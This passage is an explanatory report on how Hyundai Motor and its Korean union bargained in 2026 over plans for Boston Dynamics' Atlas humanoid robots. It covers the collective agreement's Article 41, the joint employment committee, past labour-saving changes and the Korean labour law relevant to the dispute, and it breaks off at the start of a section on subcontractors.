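# Collective bargaining over humanoid robots at Hyundai Motor in 2026

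## Hyundai, its union and the plan for Atlas

Hyundai Motor Company, the largest carmaker in South Korea, bargained with its union in 2026 over pay, job security and the use of humanoid robots. The robot is Atlas, a two-legged, two-armed machine from the American company Boston Dynamics. Hyundai plans to use it first at a car plant in the US state of Georgia, starting in 2028. In January 2026 the union warned that Hyundai could not bring in a single Atlas without an agreement between labour and management, Asia Business Daily reported. Strikes followed in the summer, and union members ratified a settlement on 31 August.

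Hyundai Motor Company, or simply Hyundai, is a carmaker in Hyundai Motor Group, which also includes the carmaker Kia, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis and the logistics firm Hyundai Glovis. The group's plan for Atlas covers Kia's plants too, but the union negotiates each year with Hyundai, its members' employer. Hyundai has 27,000 manufacturing employees in Korea, who build around 1.8 million vehicles a year, according to Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Motor Company Charts Profit-Driven Growth Roadmap at 2026 CEO Investor Day* (2026). About 60 percent of those vehicles are exported.

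The first site for Atlas is the Georgia plant, Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America (the Metaplant), near Savannah. Its workers have no union, and the Korean union has no members there. The Investor's *Nonunion workforce and rising employment temper US concerns over 2028 robot rollout* reports that Korean workers are demanding job protections, while there is no organised resistance yet at the group's American factories.

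### Boston Dynamics and its robot

Hyundai Motor Group bought 80 percent of Boston Dynamics in 2021 and later increased its stake, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker*. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that it would buy the last outside stake, around 10 percent, from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Yang and Kim reported in *Hyundai Motor Group to own Boston Dynamics in full* that the purchase would make the company a wholly owned subsidiary. In a statement that day, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) wrote more cautiously that its shareholders were "pursuing" the acquisition under existing agreements. The group did not disclose the price, which Korean media put at about $335 million.

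Boston Dynamics already sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, and Stretch, which unloads boxes in warehouses. The first version of its humanoid, Atlas, is more than a decade old, ran on hydraulics and trailed a cable. The current version is electric, and Boston Dynamics (2026) announced on 5 January that production would begin immediately at its Boston headquarters.

The product version of Atlas is about 190 cm tall and weighs about 90 kg. It can lift 50 kg briefly or hold about 30 kg steadily. It has a reach of 2.3 metres and 56 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements). A battery lasts about four hours, after which the robot walks to a charging station, swaps the battery itself and goes back to work. It can run autonomously, or a person can steer it remotely or from a tablet. Atlas has sensors that detect people nearby, so it can share a floor with them,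 whereas conventional industrial robots usually work behind fences. These specifications all come from the companies.

The group expects that people can teach Atlas most tasks in under a day, and Boston Dynamics claims that once one robot has learned a task, the whole fleet can do it immediately. Carscoops reports that each robot costs $130,000 and that Hyundai expects to recoup this on the production line within two years.

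Under the plan, Atlas's first factory job is parts sequencing. A car line builds different versions of a model one after another, so somebody has to pick the right parts for each car and lay them out in the order the cars will arrive. The robot can do this without fitting anything to a vehicle. Component assembly, which means joining parts together, comes later in the plan. The group also lists machine tending as a use for Atlas, which involves loading a machine with material and taking out the finished pieces.

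### The plan announced in January 2026

Hyundai Motor Group (2026) presented its plan on 5 January at CES, the yearly technology trade show in Las Vegas. The plan starts with a training site, the Robot Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), where robots practise movements such as lifting and turning before they work on a production line. They are then retrained repeatedly on data from the centre and from working factories.

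From 2028, Atlas is to take over sequencing work at the Metaplant, a type of process that the group described as having proven safety and quality benefits. By 2030 the group wants the robot to assemble components, and after that to handle heavy loads, repetitive motions and other complex operations. It plans to extend Atlas to each process only after the robot has been proven there, and eventually aims for adoption "across entire production sites". In a release of 9 January, Boston Dynamics (2026) said Atlas would be at the Metaplant by 2028 and gave "further global expansion by 2030" as an aim.

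To supply the robots, the group aims to have the capacity to make 30,000 units a year by 2028. It plans a new American factory of that size, as part of a $26 billion investment in the United States over four years from 2025. The 30,000 units include four-legged and logistics robots as well as humanoids, according to Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Begins Deploying Humanoids at Hyundai Motor Plant*. The figure measures production capacity, not how many robots the group will place in its own plants.

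The group called its approach "human-centered automation". Robots would do the heavy or dangerous work, while people in those plants would train and oversee the robots. In the announcement, the group did not estimate how many workers that would take or say what would happen to the rest.

### What had changed by December 2026

In August Hyundai still aimed to deploy Atlas at the Metaplant "from 2028". The main change to the plan over the year was its scale, which the group specified in May.

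In January the group spoke of demand for "tens of thousands" of Atlas robots across its network. At an investor event in Boston on 18 May, it put the number at more than 25,000 for Hyundai and Kia plants, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. Kia's plant in Georgia is to receive robots in 2029, after the Metaplant, according to eWeek's *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap.

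That headline gives 2028 as the date for all 25,000 robots, which can hardly be right if the second plant only starts in 2029. Lee (2026) wrote in September, in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, that the deployment would take place "over the next few years". The safest reading is that 25,000 is an intended total with no firm completion date.

The production target is also somewhat unclear. Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung* (2026) summarises a written interview in April in which the group's chairman said that it aimed to make up to 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2030. The January target was for 2028. Both statements can be true if the 2028 target is for capacity to make robots of every type and the 2030 target is for output of Atlas alone, but press accounts have often merged them.

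The training centre opened on schedule, with pilot operations in June and full operation from 22 September. By then Atlas was learning to prepare materials for logistics work and to sort car parts by assembly sequence, its intended first job. In August the company wrote that RMAC would grow tenfold by the end of 2026, but a month later Lee reported that the group would build a separate facility for this expansion in 2027. Either the expansion was delayed or the August statement was imprecise.

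A fuller timetable appeared on 30 October in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Newsway. It listed product models in 2026, core parts ready for mass production in 2027, full work at the American car plant in 2028 and precision assembly in 2030. In November the plan expanded beyond cars. Boston Dynamics and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will test Atlas in semiconductor manufacturing from 2027, according to *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다···로봇 사업 외연 확장* (권, 2026).

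The Investor states that Hyundai has not announced plans to deploy Atlas at its Korean plants, and nothing the group published later in the year gave a date for doing so. Hyundai's August announcement named only the Metaplant as a site for the robot. It also described a new electric-vehicle plant at Ulsan, in south-east Korea, with 108 advanced manufacturing tools and AI-based quality inspection, but mentioned no humanoids there.

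The rollout could still reach Korean plants. The group has always described it as global, and The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) refers to plans to extend the robots gradually from Georgia to other production facilities. The group also wants to make robots in Korea, at a robotics and parts cluster in Saemangeum, on the west coast, as part of an investment of about 9 trillion won, but that would not determine whether Hyundai uses them on its own lines. In 2026, the union was bargaining over robots that had not been scheduled for its members' plants.

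### The union and its yearly round

The Hyundai Motor union is a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, which belongs to the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, one of the country's two large labour federations. The branch had 39,638 members when it voted in August 2026, well above the number of manufacturing employees, because it also organises staff in areas such as sales, repair and research.

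Every year the union and the company go through a bargaining round. When the two sides do not settle early, it runs roughly as follows:

1. **Demands.** Delegates of the union adopt a list of demands, and the union sends it to the company.
2. **Talks.** Negotiators meet in a series of numbered sessions. In 2026 they needed 17 to reach a deal.
3. **Declared breakdown.** If the union judges that the talks are getting nowhere, it declares them broken down. The declaration is a procedural step towards a lawful strike, and the two sides can return to the table at any time.
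4. **State mediation.** The union applies to the labour relations commission, a state body that tries to bring the sides together. A mediator can propose terms, but neither side has to accept them. If the gap is too wide, the commission ends the process without a proposal.
5. **Strike vote.** The members vote on whether to authorise a strike. The ballot can take place while mediation is still under way.
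6. **Tentative agreement.** The negotiators sign a deal, with or without strikes beforehand. It does not yet bind anyone.
7. **Members' vote.** If a majority approves, the deal takes effect and the round is over. If the members reject it, the negotiators have to start again from the terms that failed.

Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reported that more than 86 percent of the roughly 40,000 members voted on Wednesday 24 June 2026 to back a strike. The union gained the legal right to strike a day later, when the commission ended its mediation. English-language reports sometimes call this process "arbitration", which is misleading because an arbitrator's decision would bind both sides. A union that has the right to strike can still keep negotiating without using it, and in 2026 the negotiators reached a tentative agreement on 25 August,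 two months after the vote.

### Wage talks and the collective agreement

Hyundai and its union negotiate base pay, bonuses and one-off payments every year, but they can change the collective agreement (*danche hyeobyak* in Korean) only in some years. The agreement covers working conditions, procedures and job security, and it stays in force during wage talks. Its clauses on new technology mattered once Atlas appeared.

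In recent years Hyundai and its union have renegotiated their collective agreement every second year. They negotiated it together with wages in 2023 and 2025, and negotiated wages alone in 2022 and 2024. The 2026 round fits this pattern. The Korea Times calls it "wage negotiations", and the negotiators postponed a dispute about bonuses to the collective bargaining of 2027. The schedule does not prevent the two sides from amending the agreement sooner if both want to.

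The timing meant that the technology clauses were not due for rewriting in 2026. The union could still attach separate demands to the wage talks on matters that have little to do with wages, or sign a special agreement with Hyundai. Special agreements are side documents to the main contract that cover investment, new business or jobs. The next scheduled chance to rewrite the clauses is in 2027, a year before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia.

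### Notice, consultation and consent

If Hyundai decided to have Atlas sequence parts at Ulsan, the force of any promise about technology would depend on what the company had to do before going ahead, whichever document the promise was in.

Under a right to **notice**, Hyundai would have to tell the union about the plan but could then proceed even if the union objected. A right to **consultation** would also require Hyundai to discuss the plan, hear objections and perhaps answer them, but management would still decide if the talks ended in disagreement. A right to **consent** would give the union a veto, because the plan would have to wait until the union agreed. The union claimed this third right in its January warning.

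English reports can blur the difference between consultation and consent, because "labour-management talks" and "labour-management agreement" sound similar. The Korean terms, *hyeobui* (consultation) and *habui* (consent), are also close, but a clause that uses one instead of the other gives the union a very different right.

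## What the agreements already required before 2026

When the union issued its January warning, Hyundai's collective agreement already required the company to decide jointly with the union on changes that affect employment. Giving work at Ulsan to a robot would almost certainly be such a change. The rule applies to the plant in Georgia only indirectly.

### Article 41

The rule is in Article 41 of the agreement. Herald Business' *Production overhaul for next year at risk as wage talks collapse* quoted one sentence of it in June 2026. The company and the union must take "matters affecting employment" to the Job Security Committee, where these are to be "deliberated and decided by labor and management". This committee, also called the Employment Stability Committee in English, is the joint body that negotiates how changes in production affect staffing. Press reports mostly paraphrase the rest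 of the agreement, so its exact terms on new machinery, or on transfers between jobs and plants, are less certain.

The sentence applies when a change affects employment. It does not list machines or methods, so a robot would count if it changed or eliminated somebody's job, just as a rebuilt factory or a model moved to another plant would. It does not specify who decides whether a change affects employment. This matters for small trials, in which Hyundai could install a machine without moving anyone.

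The article appears to require the union's consent. The Korean wording is probably *simui uigyeol*, meaning deliberation (*simui*) and formal decision (*uigyeol*). Deliberation alone would amount to consultation, but a decision "by labor and management" needs both sides. Herald Business read the article this way, writing that Hyundai cannot carry out restructuring that affects employment without union approval, whereas Tesla's top managers can rearrange production lines on their own.

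Hyundai must show the committee a plan to get a decision, so the procedure gives the committee notice. But the quoted sentence sets no deadline. Hyundai could develop a plan for years and bring it to the committee shortly before it wanted to start.

The sentence also contains no rule for a deadlock. Read literally, a change that needs a joint decision has to wait until there is one. In *한국 자동차산업 단체교섭구조의 국제비교와 최근 경향*, a comparison of bargaining systems for the Korea Labor Institute, Cho Seong-jae (2003) described how Germany's carmakers resolve such deadlocks. German works councils, which represent employees inside a company, have rights to information, consultation, consent and joint decision. They may not strike, and disputes they cannot resolve go to labour courts or similar bodies. At Hyundai, the organisation that sits on the committee also calls strikes, so a deadlock can easily become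 a contest of bargaining power. Whether a Korean court would stop the company from going ahead alone depends on the law as well as the clause.

The union has had wide rights of this kind since at least 2003. That year's bargaining round brought 42 days of partial and full strikes and ended largely on the union's terms, with a bigger role for the union in management decisions and stronger job guarantees. Article 41 may be older or newer than that deal. Cho judged that the 2003 agreement gave Hyundai's workers almost complete job security, and recalled that the conflict over the company's attempted layoffs in 1998 came close to a "war". This history explains why later disputes at Hyundai have rarely been about dismissals and more about whether the company replaces people who retire, who has to move to another line, and which plant gets which car.

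### What the Employment Stability Committee decides

Early accounts suggest that the committee worked like a study group. Kim's *Changing Labor Relations at Hyundai Motor Company Amid Future Cars and COVID-19* dates its first launch to January 2019 and describes its purpose as a joint response to future changes in employment. The full committee met monthly, heard from outside experts and finished its work that October. A second committee, which dealt mainly with retraining, started at Ulsan in May 2020. Eleven company and union representatives attended the opening, including Hyundai's president and the head of the union branch, and seven outside experts joined as advisers.

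By October 2021 a committee of the same name was allocating cars to factories. Yu reported in *Hyundai Motor Agrees to Transfer Staria Production from Ulsan Plant 4* that the committee had agreed at a full meeting to move part of Staria van production from Ulsan to the Jeonju plant, which was short of work. Hyundai also could not build the Palisade, a large sport utility vehicle, fast enough and had been considering production abroad. At the same meeting, the two sides agreed to build 20,000 more Palisades at domestic plants instead.

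It is not entirely clear how the two roles fit together. Kim did not connect the 2019 launch with Article 41, and the press may be using one name for both a standing committee and a series of time-limited study rounds. The standing role matters more for the robot question, and the committee clearly had that role by 2026. On 18 June it held its fourth meeting on two large plans, to rebuild part of the Ulsan complex and to transfer North American production to factories in the United States. Herald Business reported the same month that Hyundai had also brought the committee a plan to cut transmission output at Ulsan from 360,000 units to 200,000 and outsource some of the work to an affiliate, which the union fiercely opposed.

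The June meeting took place six days after the union declared the wage talks broken down. The committee works separately from those talks, so a breakdown over pay does not automatically stop it. The separation is not very firm, though. After the strike vote, the union considered combining the American transfer and the Ulsan rebuilding with wages in a single set of demands. Problems that the committee could not solve would then have become part of a strike campaign.

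An agreement can also fail because of disputes within the union. Workers at different plants compete for the same models, because a plant with a popular car has secure jobs. During the 2021 talks on the Palisade, union officials from Ulsan Plant 4 and Jeonju came to blows, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Increase Palisade Production, Allocate Ioniq 7*. Two years later Hyundai again wanted more Palisades, and officials at Plant 4 asked in return for the new electric Ioniq 7, which was likely to go to the Asan plant. One of them described negotiation and struggle as "our two cards". So even when the national press reports that "the union" has agreed or refused, the company may have had to satisfy officials at a particular plant with specific demands.

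### How many workers a line gets

A second negotiation covers how many people work on each production line. Koreans in the industry call it by the English term "man-hour", which Yu explained in *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management Reach Man-Hour Agreement* as the amount of work one worker can do in an hour.

An invented example shows why the measure matters. Suppose one part of a line handles 30 cars an hour and each car needs 20 minutes of work there. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, which requires ten workers. If a machine does six of the 20 minutes on each car, the remaining 420 minutes require seven workers. The company and the union can dispute how long a task takes, how fast the line should run and how much slack people need. The union has an interest in a high estimate of the work, and the company in a low one.

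Hyundai and the union had such a dispute over the Ioniq 5, the company's first model designed only as an electric car. An electric car has about 30 percent fewer parts than one with a combustion engine, so Ulsan Plant 1 would need fewer people to build it. The talks dragged on, and in January 2021 some union members halted the line building test vehicles. The two sides reached agreement early on 10 March, after an all-night meeting. The deal reportedly moved either work or workers to other production lines, but the English report is too garbled to tell which.

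Hyundai had strong reasons to settle by then. Korean customers had ordered more than 35,000 Ioniq 5s in advance, 23,760 of them on the first day, and a company official said that delays could seriously harm customers. Union members could therefore put pressure on the company just by delaying the car while buyers were waiting.

Yu described the staffing talks as a separate negotiation but did not name a clause or committee. Cutting the number of workers on a line clearly affects employment, so Article 41 would seem to apply regardless. If Atlas came to Ulsan, the two sides would probably first quantify its effect in these talks. Its first planned task, sequencing parts, takes a certain number of minutes per car. They would have to agree how many of those minutes people would no longer work and what those people would do instead.

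### The one-kit case

In 2020 the union accepted a new method of supplying parts that Hyundai had proposed for Ulsan Plant 3, even though it needed fewer workers. The method, which Hyundai called "one-kit", supplies the line with parts as a set and was meant to simplify the work. Of all the changes the union has agreed to, this is probably the closest to Atlas's first job, sequencing, which also involves how parts reach the line.

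In 2019, outside advisers to the first Employment Stability Committee concluded that changes in production technology would unavoidably cut about 20 percent of Hyundai's manufacturing workforce by 2025. The company and the union then reached what Kim called a partial consensus. They would shrink the workforce through natural attrition, leaving some retirees' jobs unfilled, and they accepted that the remaining workers would need retraining and sometimes a different job.

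The consensus did not extend to hiring. In February 2020, Woo reported in *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Dongchaeimong* that 30 percent of the production workforce would retire by 2025. The union wanted the company to replace them, but management said it would not hire additional workers. If 30 percent of workers left and technology removed 20 percent of the jobs, as forecast, the company could make the whole cut without dismissing anyone and would still need to fill about a third of the vacancies. Replacing every retiree would have prevented the cut, while hiring no one would have reduced the workforce by more than the advisers thought necessary.

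Hyundai then introduced one-kit with the union's agreement, which Woo and Kim, in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'*, considered the decisive condition for the change. Agreeing was a real concession because some employees at Plant 3 would have to move to other work. Many members were close to retirement and preferred the work they knew, and the union had long found such transfers hard to accept.

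The union was more willing than usual, partly because car sales had collapsed in the pandemic and its members expected electric cars to change their work whatever they did. Union members had test-driven Teslas to see how far ahead Tesla was. The union also hoped to gain from the crisis. Foreign plants were running well below capacity, so it proposed that Hyundai bring some of their production to Korea and keep domestic output at 1.74 million vehicles a year.

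A change of method that reduced staffing triggered the procedure, and in practice the change needed the union's consent. Woo and Kim did not say how many jobs one-kit removed at Plant 3 or which body approved it, so it is unclear from this case whether the committee took a formal decision under Article 41. The case does show that the union could accept a labour-saving method if no one was dismissed, staffing fell over time, and displaced workers were given new work.

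The union's membership suggests how far attrition can go. It fell about 15 percent in four years, from 46,413 in July 2022 to 39,638 in August 2026. Membership is only a rough guide to the number of factory jobs, but a union can lose many of its members through attrition without any dismissals, and a promise that nobody will lose their job to a robot would not prevent that.

### What the deals of 2022, 2023 and 2025 added

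The later agreements mostly contain promises about what Hyundai will build in Korea. They supplement Article 41, because a right to take part in decisions about jobs is worth less if the company invests abroad.

The 2022 deal included a special agreement on investment in domestic plants. Choi reported in *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management Conclude Wage Negotiations Without Strikes* that Hyundai agreed to build an electric car factory inside the Ulsan complex and to hire new production and technical staff in the first half of 2023. Members approved the deal with 61.9 percent of the votes. According to Herald Business, the two sides also agreed that year to rebuild the old Ulsan plants in phases.

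That last promise shows the limits of a special agreement. Four years later both sides still wanted the rebuilding, but in mid-June 2026 they had not agreed what would happen to the workers during the roughly 40 months of construction. The union demanded paid leave for the whole period and rejected transfers imposed by the company, while management called the full leave impractical and wanted a shorter one or reassignments. They settled part of this in late June in a deal on Ulsan Plant 1. The rebuilt factories are also to be much more automated, with robots, conveyors and inspection equipment that adjust production using live data. The union expected this to eliminate jobs and change the pace of work, so automation was on the committee's agenda in 2026 even though Hyundai had scheduled no humanoids for Korea.

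In 2023 the two sides signed a special agreement on future co-growth. Its most concrete element was a new plant for limited editions, very expensive models and cars based on new concepts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Labor and Management, Special Agreement for Future Co-Growth*. The agreement was meant to reassure union members who made engines and transmissions, since electric cars need neither in their present form. It is doubtful that the plant could employ many of them. Hyundai had not decided when it would open, how large it would be or what it would make, but it was likely to be smaller than a normal car factory, which needs to produce 200,000 to 300,000 vehicles a year to be efficient.

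The main 2023 deal matters more for robots. In it the union accepted hypercasting, a method that forms a vehicle body in one piece instead of having workers and machines weld many parts together. Hyundai planned to use it from 2026, about three years after the union agreed. *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that the deal also provided for 800 new technical workers, Hyundai's name for its regular production employees. The newspaper did not say that the hiring was in exchange for hypercasting, but members voted on both as one package, along with record pay increases, and 58.8 percent were in favour.

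This is good evidence that Hyundai routinely took major production technology to the union, but weaker evidence that it was required to. A company may seek agreement because a clause requires it, or because it wants members to vote for a deal and then work with the new equipment.

The 2025 round was the last scheduled chance to write a rule about robots into the collective agreement before Hyundai announced its plan for Atlas. According to the Asia Business Daily's summary of the tentative deal of 9 September 2025, Hyundai and the union would promote the training of software specialists and the production of core parts for next-generation powertrains at domestic plants, partly to protect jobs. A joint task force would keep discussing working hours and the wage system. The summary included no duty to tell the union about robots or new businesses, though the newspaper may have left out a minor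 clause of that kind.

The union had wanted early information for some time. In January 2021, Changhwan Lee reported on a union document that called on management to share its plans for new cars and future investment. The union would in turn take more responsibility for quality and productivity. It probably was not receiving this information regularly, or it would not have asked. The Korea Times reported that the company and the union agreed in August 2026 to share information on new projects, which suggests that any earlier duty to do so had not satisfied the union.

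### Does this amount to a veto over robots?

The union's January warning covered every robot, whatever its task. Article 41, as quoted, supports a narrower claim, because it applies to effects on employment, and some ways of introducing a robot may not have any.

The clearest case would be a fleet of Atlas robots taking over sequencing at an existing Ulsan line. The people who do that work now would have to move to other jobs, or Hyundai would leave their positions unfilled when they retired. As Article 41 is worded, Hyundai would need a joint decision first. The one-kit case supports this reading, since the workers who stayed with the company also had to change jobs and Hyundai had the union's agreement.

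A trial is a harder case. Hyundai could put two robots beside a line for six months, keep every worker in place and maintain that employment was unaffected. The union would presumably answer that the company runs a trial only because it intends to replace people later. Both positions are reasonable, and the quoted sentence is not specific enough to settle the dispute. If "not a single robot" is meant literally, it goes beyond the text most clearly in the case of a trial.

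Hyundai could also design a new factory around robots from the start and argue that it had cut no jobs, since nobody had worked there before. This argument would probably not help it much in Ulsan, because workers for a new line tend to come from older ones, and the Ioniq 5 dispute was already about how many people a new car needed before full production had begun. But the union would be in a weaker position negotiating over jobs that might have existed than defending jobs that people hold.

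Past disputes also suggest that "veto" may be too strong a word. In the cases above, Hyundai sought the union's agreement, sometimes waited for it, and eventually got the method or transfer it wanted, subject to conditions. The union used its right mainly to delay changes and influence their terms. However, newspapers report deals and open conflicts, and they would not have reported a plan that managers dropped early because they expected the union to refuse. The union's power could therefore be greater than the reported cases suggest.

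The union was right that Hyundai could not simply replace its members with Atlas in Korea, but it overstated its case if it meant that the agreement barred every robot regardless of what the robot did. As a warning to management, the statement did not have to be precise about clauses, but the difference would matter once the two sides argued over a particular machine.

### Whether the agreements reach Georgia

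The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) reports that the union's opposition extended to assembly lines in Korea "and abroad". However, the agreement gives the union very little basis for stopping the plan at the Metaplant.

If Atlas sequences parts in Georgia for cars that Hyundai already builds there, it affects the jobs of American employees, and the quoted part of Article 41 does not require Hyundai to ask the Korean union about those jobs. The American employees have no union, so they also have no agreement they could use to block the robot. Cho's comparison explains that even at unionized American carmakers, the union has traditionally left business decisions to management and concentrated on detailed rules about jobs inside the plant.

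Decisions about foreign plants can still come under Article 41 when they change employment in Korea. The 2021 Palisade decision was partly about whether to build cars abroad. In 2026 the committee was discussing a much larger change, moving production of roughly 200,000 Tucson hybrids and Palisades a year from Korean plants to American ones. Ulsan builds both models. Of the 410,000 Tucsons and Palisades that Hyundai produced in Korea in 2025, 208,000 went to the United States, so the move would end nearly all of those exports.

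The union's main fear was that Korean output would fall below 1.74 million vehicles a year, which it has long regarded as the minimum needed to keep its members employed. Losing the 200,000 Tucsons and Palisades would cut output from around 1.8 million to about 1.6 million unless other models filled the gap. Herald Business described the 1.74 million figure as a production target, but it is unclear whether the company is bound to it or both sides have come to treat it as normal.

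Robots could affect this calculation indirectly, by making the Metaplant cheaper to run and so giving Hyundai another reason to build cars there. Hyundai already had several reasons. American demand for the two models exceeded what its factories could make, tariffs and shipping added to the cost of exports, and the Metaplant ran at only 38.2 percent of capacity in the first quarter of 2026. Hyundai expected its American output to rise from 460,000 vehicles in 2026 to 660,000 in 2027, before any Atlas works at the Metaplant. The union could demand a joint decision on the transfer because it takes work from Ulsan, but could not easily turn that into a right to decide which machines build the cars once production has moved.

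The company had also begun preparing before the committee reached a decision, bringing workers from its American plants to Korea for training and passing on the know-how for the two models. So Hyundai apparently felt free to prepare for a change before negotiating about the jobs, even where Article 41 requires consent. It could do the same with Atlas by training the robot and showing that it works in Georgia, where it doesn't need the Korean union's agreement, and going to the committee only when it wants to use the robot on a Korean line.

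## What Korean law adds to these clauses

If Hyundai put Atlas to work at Ulsan without the union's consent, it would probably break its own collective agreement, but no Korean statute would clearly require it to remove the robot. By statute, an employer only has to consult its employees about new machinery, whereas Article 41 of Hyundai's agreement requires a joint decision. The law on whether courts enforce such clauses, and on when a union may strike over a management decision, matters more. The strike rules changed in March 2026, and no Korean court has yet applied either the old or the new rules to a humanoid robot.

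### The statutory minimum

The Act on the Promotion of Employees' Participation and Cooperation (the Participation Act) requires a labour-management council at workplaces with 30 or more people. Each side has the same number of members, between three and ten, and the council meets every three months. If a union represents a majority of the workers, it chooses the workers' members.

The act creates three levels of duty, which correspond to notice, consultation and consent. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, the matters most relevant to robots are these:

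| Duty of the employer | Matters that could involve a robot |
|---|---|
| Notice (Article 22) | Overall management plans, quarterly production plans, workforce plans |
| Consultation (Article 20) | New machinery and technology, improvement of work processes, general rules on transfers, retraining and dismissals for technological reasons |
| Consent (Article 21) | The basic plan for training employees, the creation of joint labour-management committees |

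Hyundai would have to consult the council about installing Atlas, but would not need its consent. It would need consent for a basic plan to retrain the workers whom the robots displaced. The translation used here is of the 2010 text. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2022) also lists the later version, which mainly changed how employees elect their representatives.

The workers' members of the council can ask for documents before a meeting, although the company may withhold business secrets, which a plan for robots could easily contain. The council may also vote on a matter that only requires consultation. If Hyundai's members voted for a rule on robots, the company would have to carry it out, and anyone who failed to without good reason could face a fine of up to 10 million won. But those members could vote against the rule. The act sets a fine of up to 2 million won for not holding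 the regular meetings, but no specific fine for installing a machine without consultation.

The Participation Act also does not affect collective bargaining, so a union can negotiate a stronger right than the statute gives it, as the Hyundai union did with Article 41.

### When a management decision was open to bargaining

Until March 2026, the Trade Union and Labor Relations Adjustment Act (the Trade Union Act) defined an industrial dispute as a disagreement over terms of employment, which the older English text lists as wages, working hours, welfare, dismissal and "other treatments". Korean courts distinguished these subjects from decisions reserved for management, over which a union could not lawfully strike.

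The Supreme Court applied this distinction on 11 January 2002 in a case about the National Health Insurance Corporation. Moon Mu-gi's case note for the Korea Labor Institute (2002) sets out the facts. In May 2000, as the corporation was being formed from older insurance bodies, union leaders demanded changes to its internal rules on how it organised departments and work. They told members to obstruct an office move. Members also occupied its headquarters, confined its chairman and injured an official.

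The court applied four tests to the strike. A party capable of collective bargaining has to call it, its purpose has to be to maintain or improve working conditions, its timing and procedure have to follow the law, and its methods have to stay within proper limits, without violence. The strike failed the test of purpose because the employer had discretion over merging departments and dividing up their work, and the occupation failed the test of methods.

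The judges also concluded from the union's slogans that the dispute was really about reorganisation, rather than a pay dispute with reorganisation as a side demand. This suggests that under the old law, a Hyundai strike mainly over wages that included a demand about robots would have been safer than one solely to keep robots out.

In February 2002 the Supreme Court of Korea ruled that unions could not, in principle, bargain over whether a company carries out layoffs or merges parts of its business. Four dissenting judges restated this rule in the court's *2018다296229 단체교섭청구의 소* (2026), a judgment of 21 May about a shipbuilder's subcontractors. They distinguished bargaining over a decision to merge or cut processes from bargaining over how to avoid dismissals afterwards. At Hyundai, the first would be a demand not to install Atlas, and the second a demand to keep the affected workers employed.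 Even before 2026, unions had a much stronger legal basis for the second demand.

### How judges read a promise to agree

An employer can give up some of its discretion by contract. If Hyundai has promised not to change workers' jobs without a joint decision, it cannot avoid that promise just because the law did not require it.

However, a judge can find that a clause requiring the union's agreement (*habui*) to a management decision obliges the employer only to consult. Under the Supreme Court's February 2002 ruling on restructuring, a court should not conclude from such a clause alone that the employer has surrendered its right to manage. It must also consider how the clause came about, what the rest of the collective agreement provides and whether the union shares responsibility for running the business.

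Consent clauses have had more force in cases about individual employees. If a company has promised to seek the union's consent before a dismissal, a dismissal without it is generally void unless the union has abused its right to refuse. The legal database LegalEngine carries a Supreme Court ruling on one such case, in which the company had dismissed a union chair who had led a strike. The court did not find abuse, because the grounds for dismissal were not obvious and the union had not relied on the consent clause alone when it objected.

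Article 41 falls between these two situations, because a robot is an investment but can also change someone's job. The union could cite the clause's wording and Hyundai's past practice of seeking its agreement. Hyundai could reply that the union bears no responsibility for whether an investment pays off. A court would probably be more willing to enforce the clause against compulsory transfers than against installing the robot. The union would also do better to object specifically to a particular use of Atlas, since refusing every robot without giving reasons could look like abuse.

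### What the Yellow Envelope Act changed

The Yellow Envelope Act's amendments to the Trade Union Act took effect on 10 March 2026, before that year's wage talks. The Act's nickname refers to the envelopes in which supporters sent money to strikers who owed their employer damages. The amendments made it harder to claim such damages from individual workers and widened the definition of an employer. The most important change for bargaining over robots is that industrial disputes now include disagreements over business decisions that affect working conditions.

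So a strike may now concern a business decision, and it is no longer unlawful just because its subject is considered a management matter. A strike to stop Atlas from taking over sequencing at Ulsan would fit the new definition well, because the robot would displace workers. A strike against the robots in Georgia would be much harder to justify unless the union could show an effect on jobs in Korea. It is unclear how direct the effect must be, and whether a union may oppose the decision itself or only bargain over its consequences.

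In draft guidance from December 2025, the Ministry of Employment and Labor took the fairly narrow view that a merger, sale or investment is not by itself a subject for bargaining. Under the guidance, demands about job security become a subject for bargaining once layoffs or transfers can objectively be expected. A union can answer that the amended definition covers the decision itself as well as its effects, and that the guidance does not bind courts.

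The ministry's test also creates a timing problem. In June Hyundai told the union that it was premature to predict how AI would affect employment, Herald Business reported. If that argument were accepted, the union might have no right to bargain until Hyundai had already bought the robots. The argument would weaken once Hyundai named a Korean line and the tasks Atlas would do there. Hyundai also argued that existing laws, including the Personal Information Protection Act and the AI Basic Act, gave enough protection. But neither of those two is a labour law, and the company did not point to anything in them that would give a union a say over who loses work to a machine.

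Employers object that nearly every investment changes somebody's work, so unions could strike over almost any business plan. Financial News' June editorial *Recognizing Even Company Cafeterias as Bargaining Targets Will Deepen Confusion* (2026) said business groups' fears had become reality, although it was mainly about who counts as an employer. For a strike to be lawful, though, the business decision must affect working conditions, and the union must still bargain, go through mediation, hold a vote and avoid violence. Even a lawful strike doesn't oblige the company to give in. Employers do have a point about uncertainty, since nobody can say in advance how strong the link to working conditions must be.

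### The subcontractors' case at Ulsan

The first major test of the act at Hyundai concerned its subcontractors. The amended law treats a company as an employer of workers it has no contract with if it has real and specific control over their working conditions, but only to the extent of that control. Ten unions of subcontracted workers asked Hyundai to bargain and then complained that it had not posted the required notice of their request.

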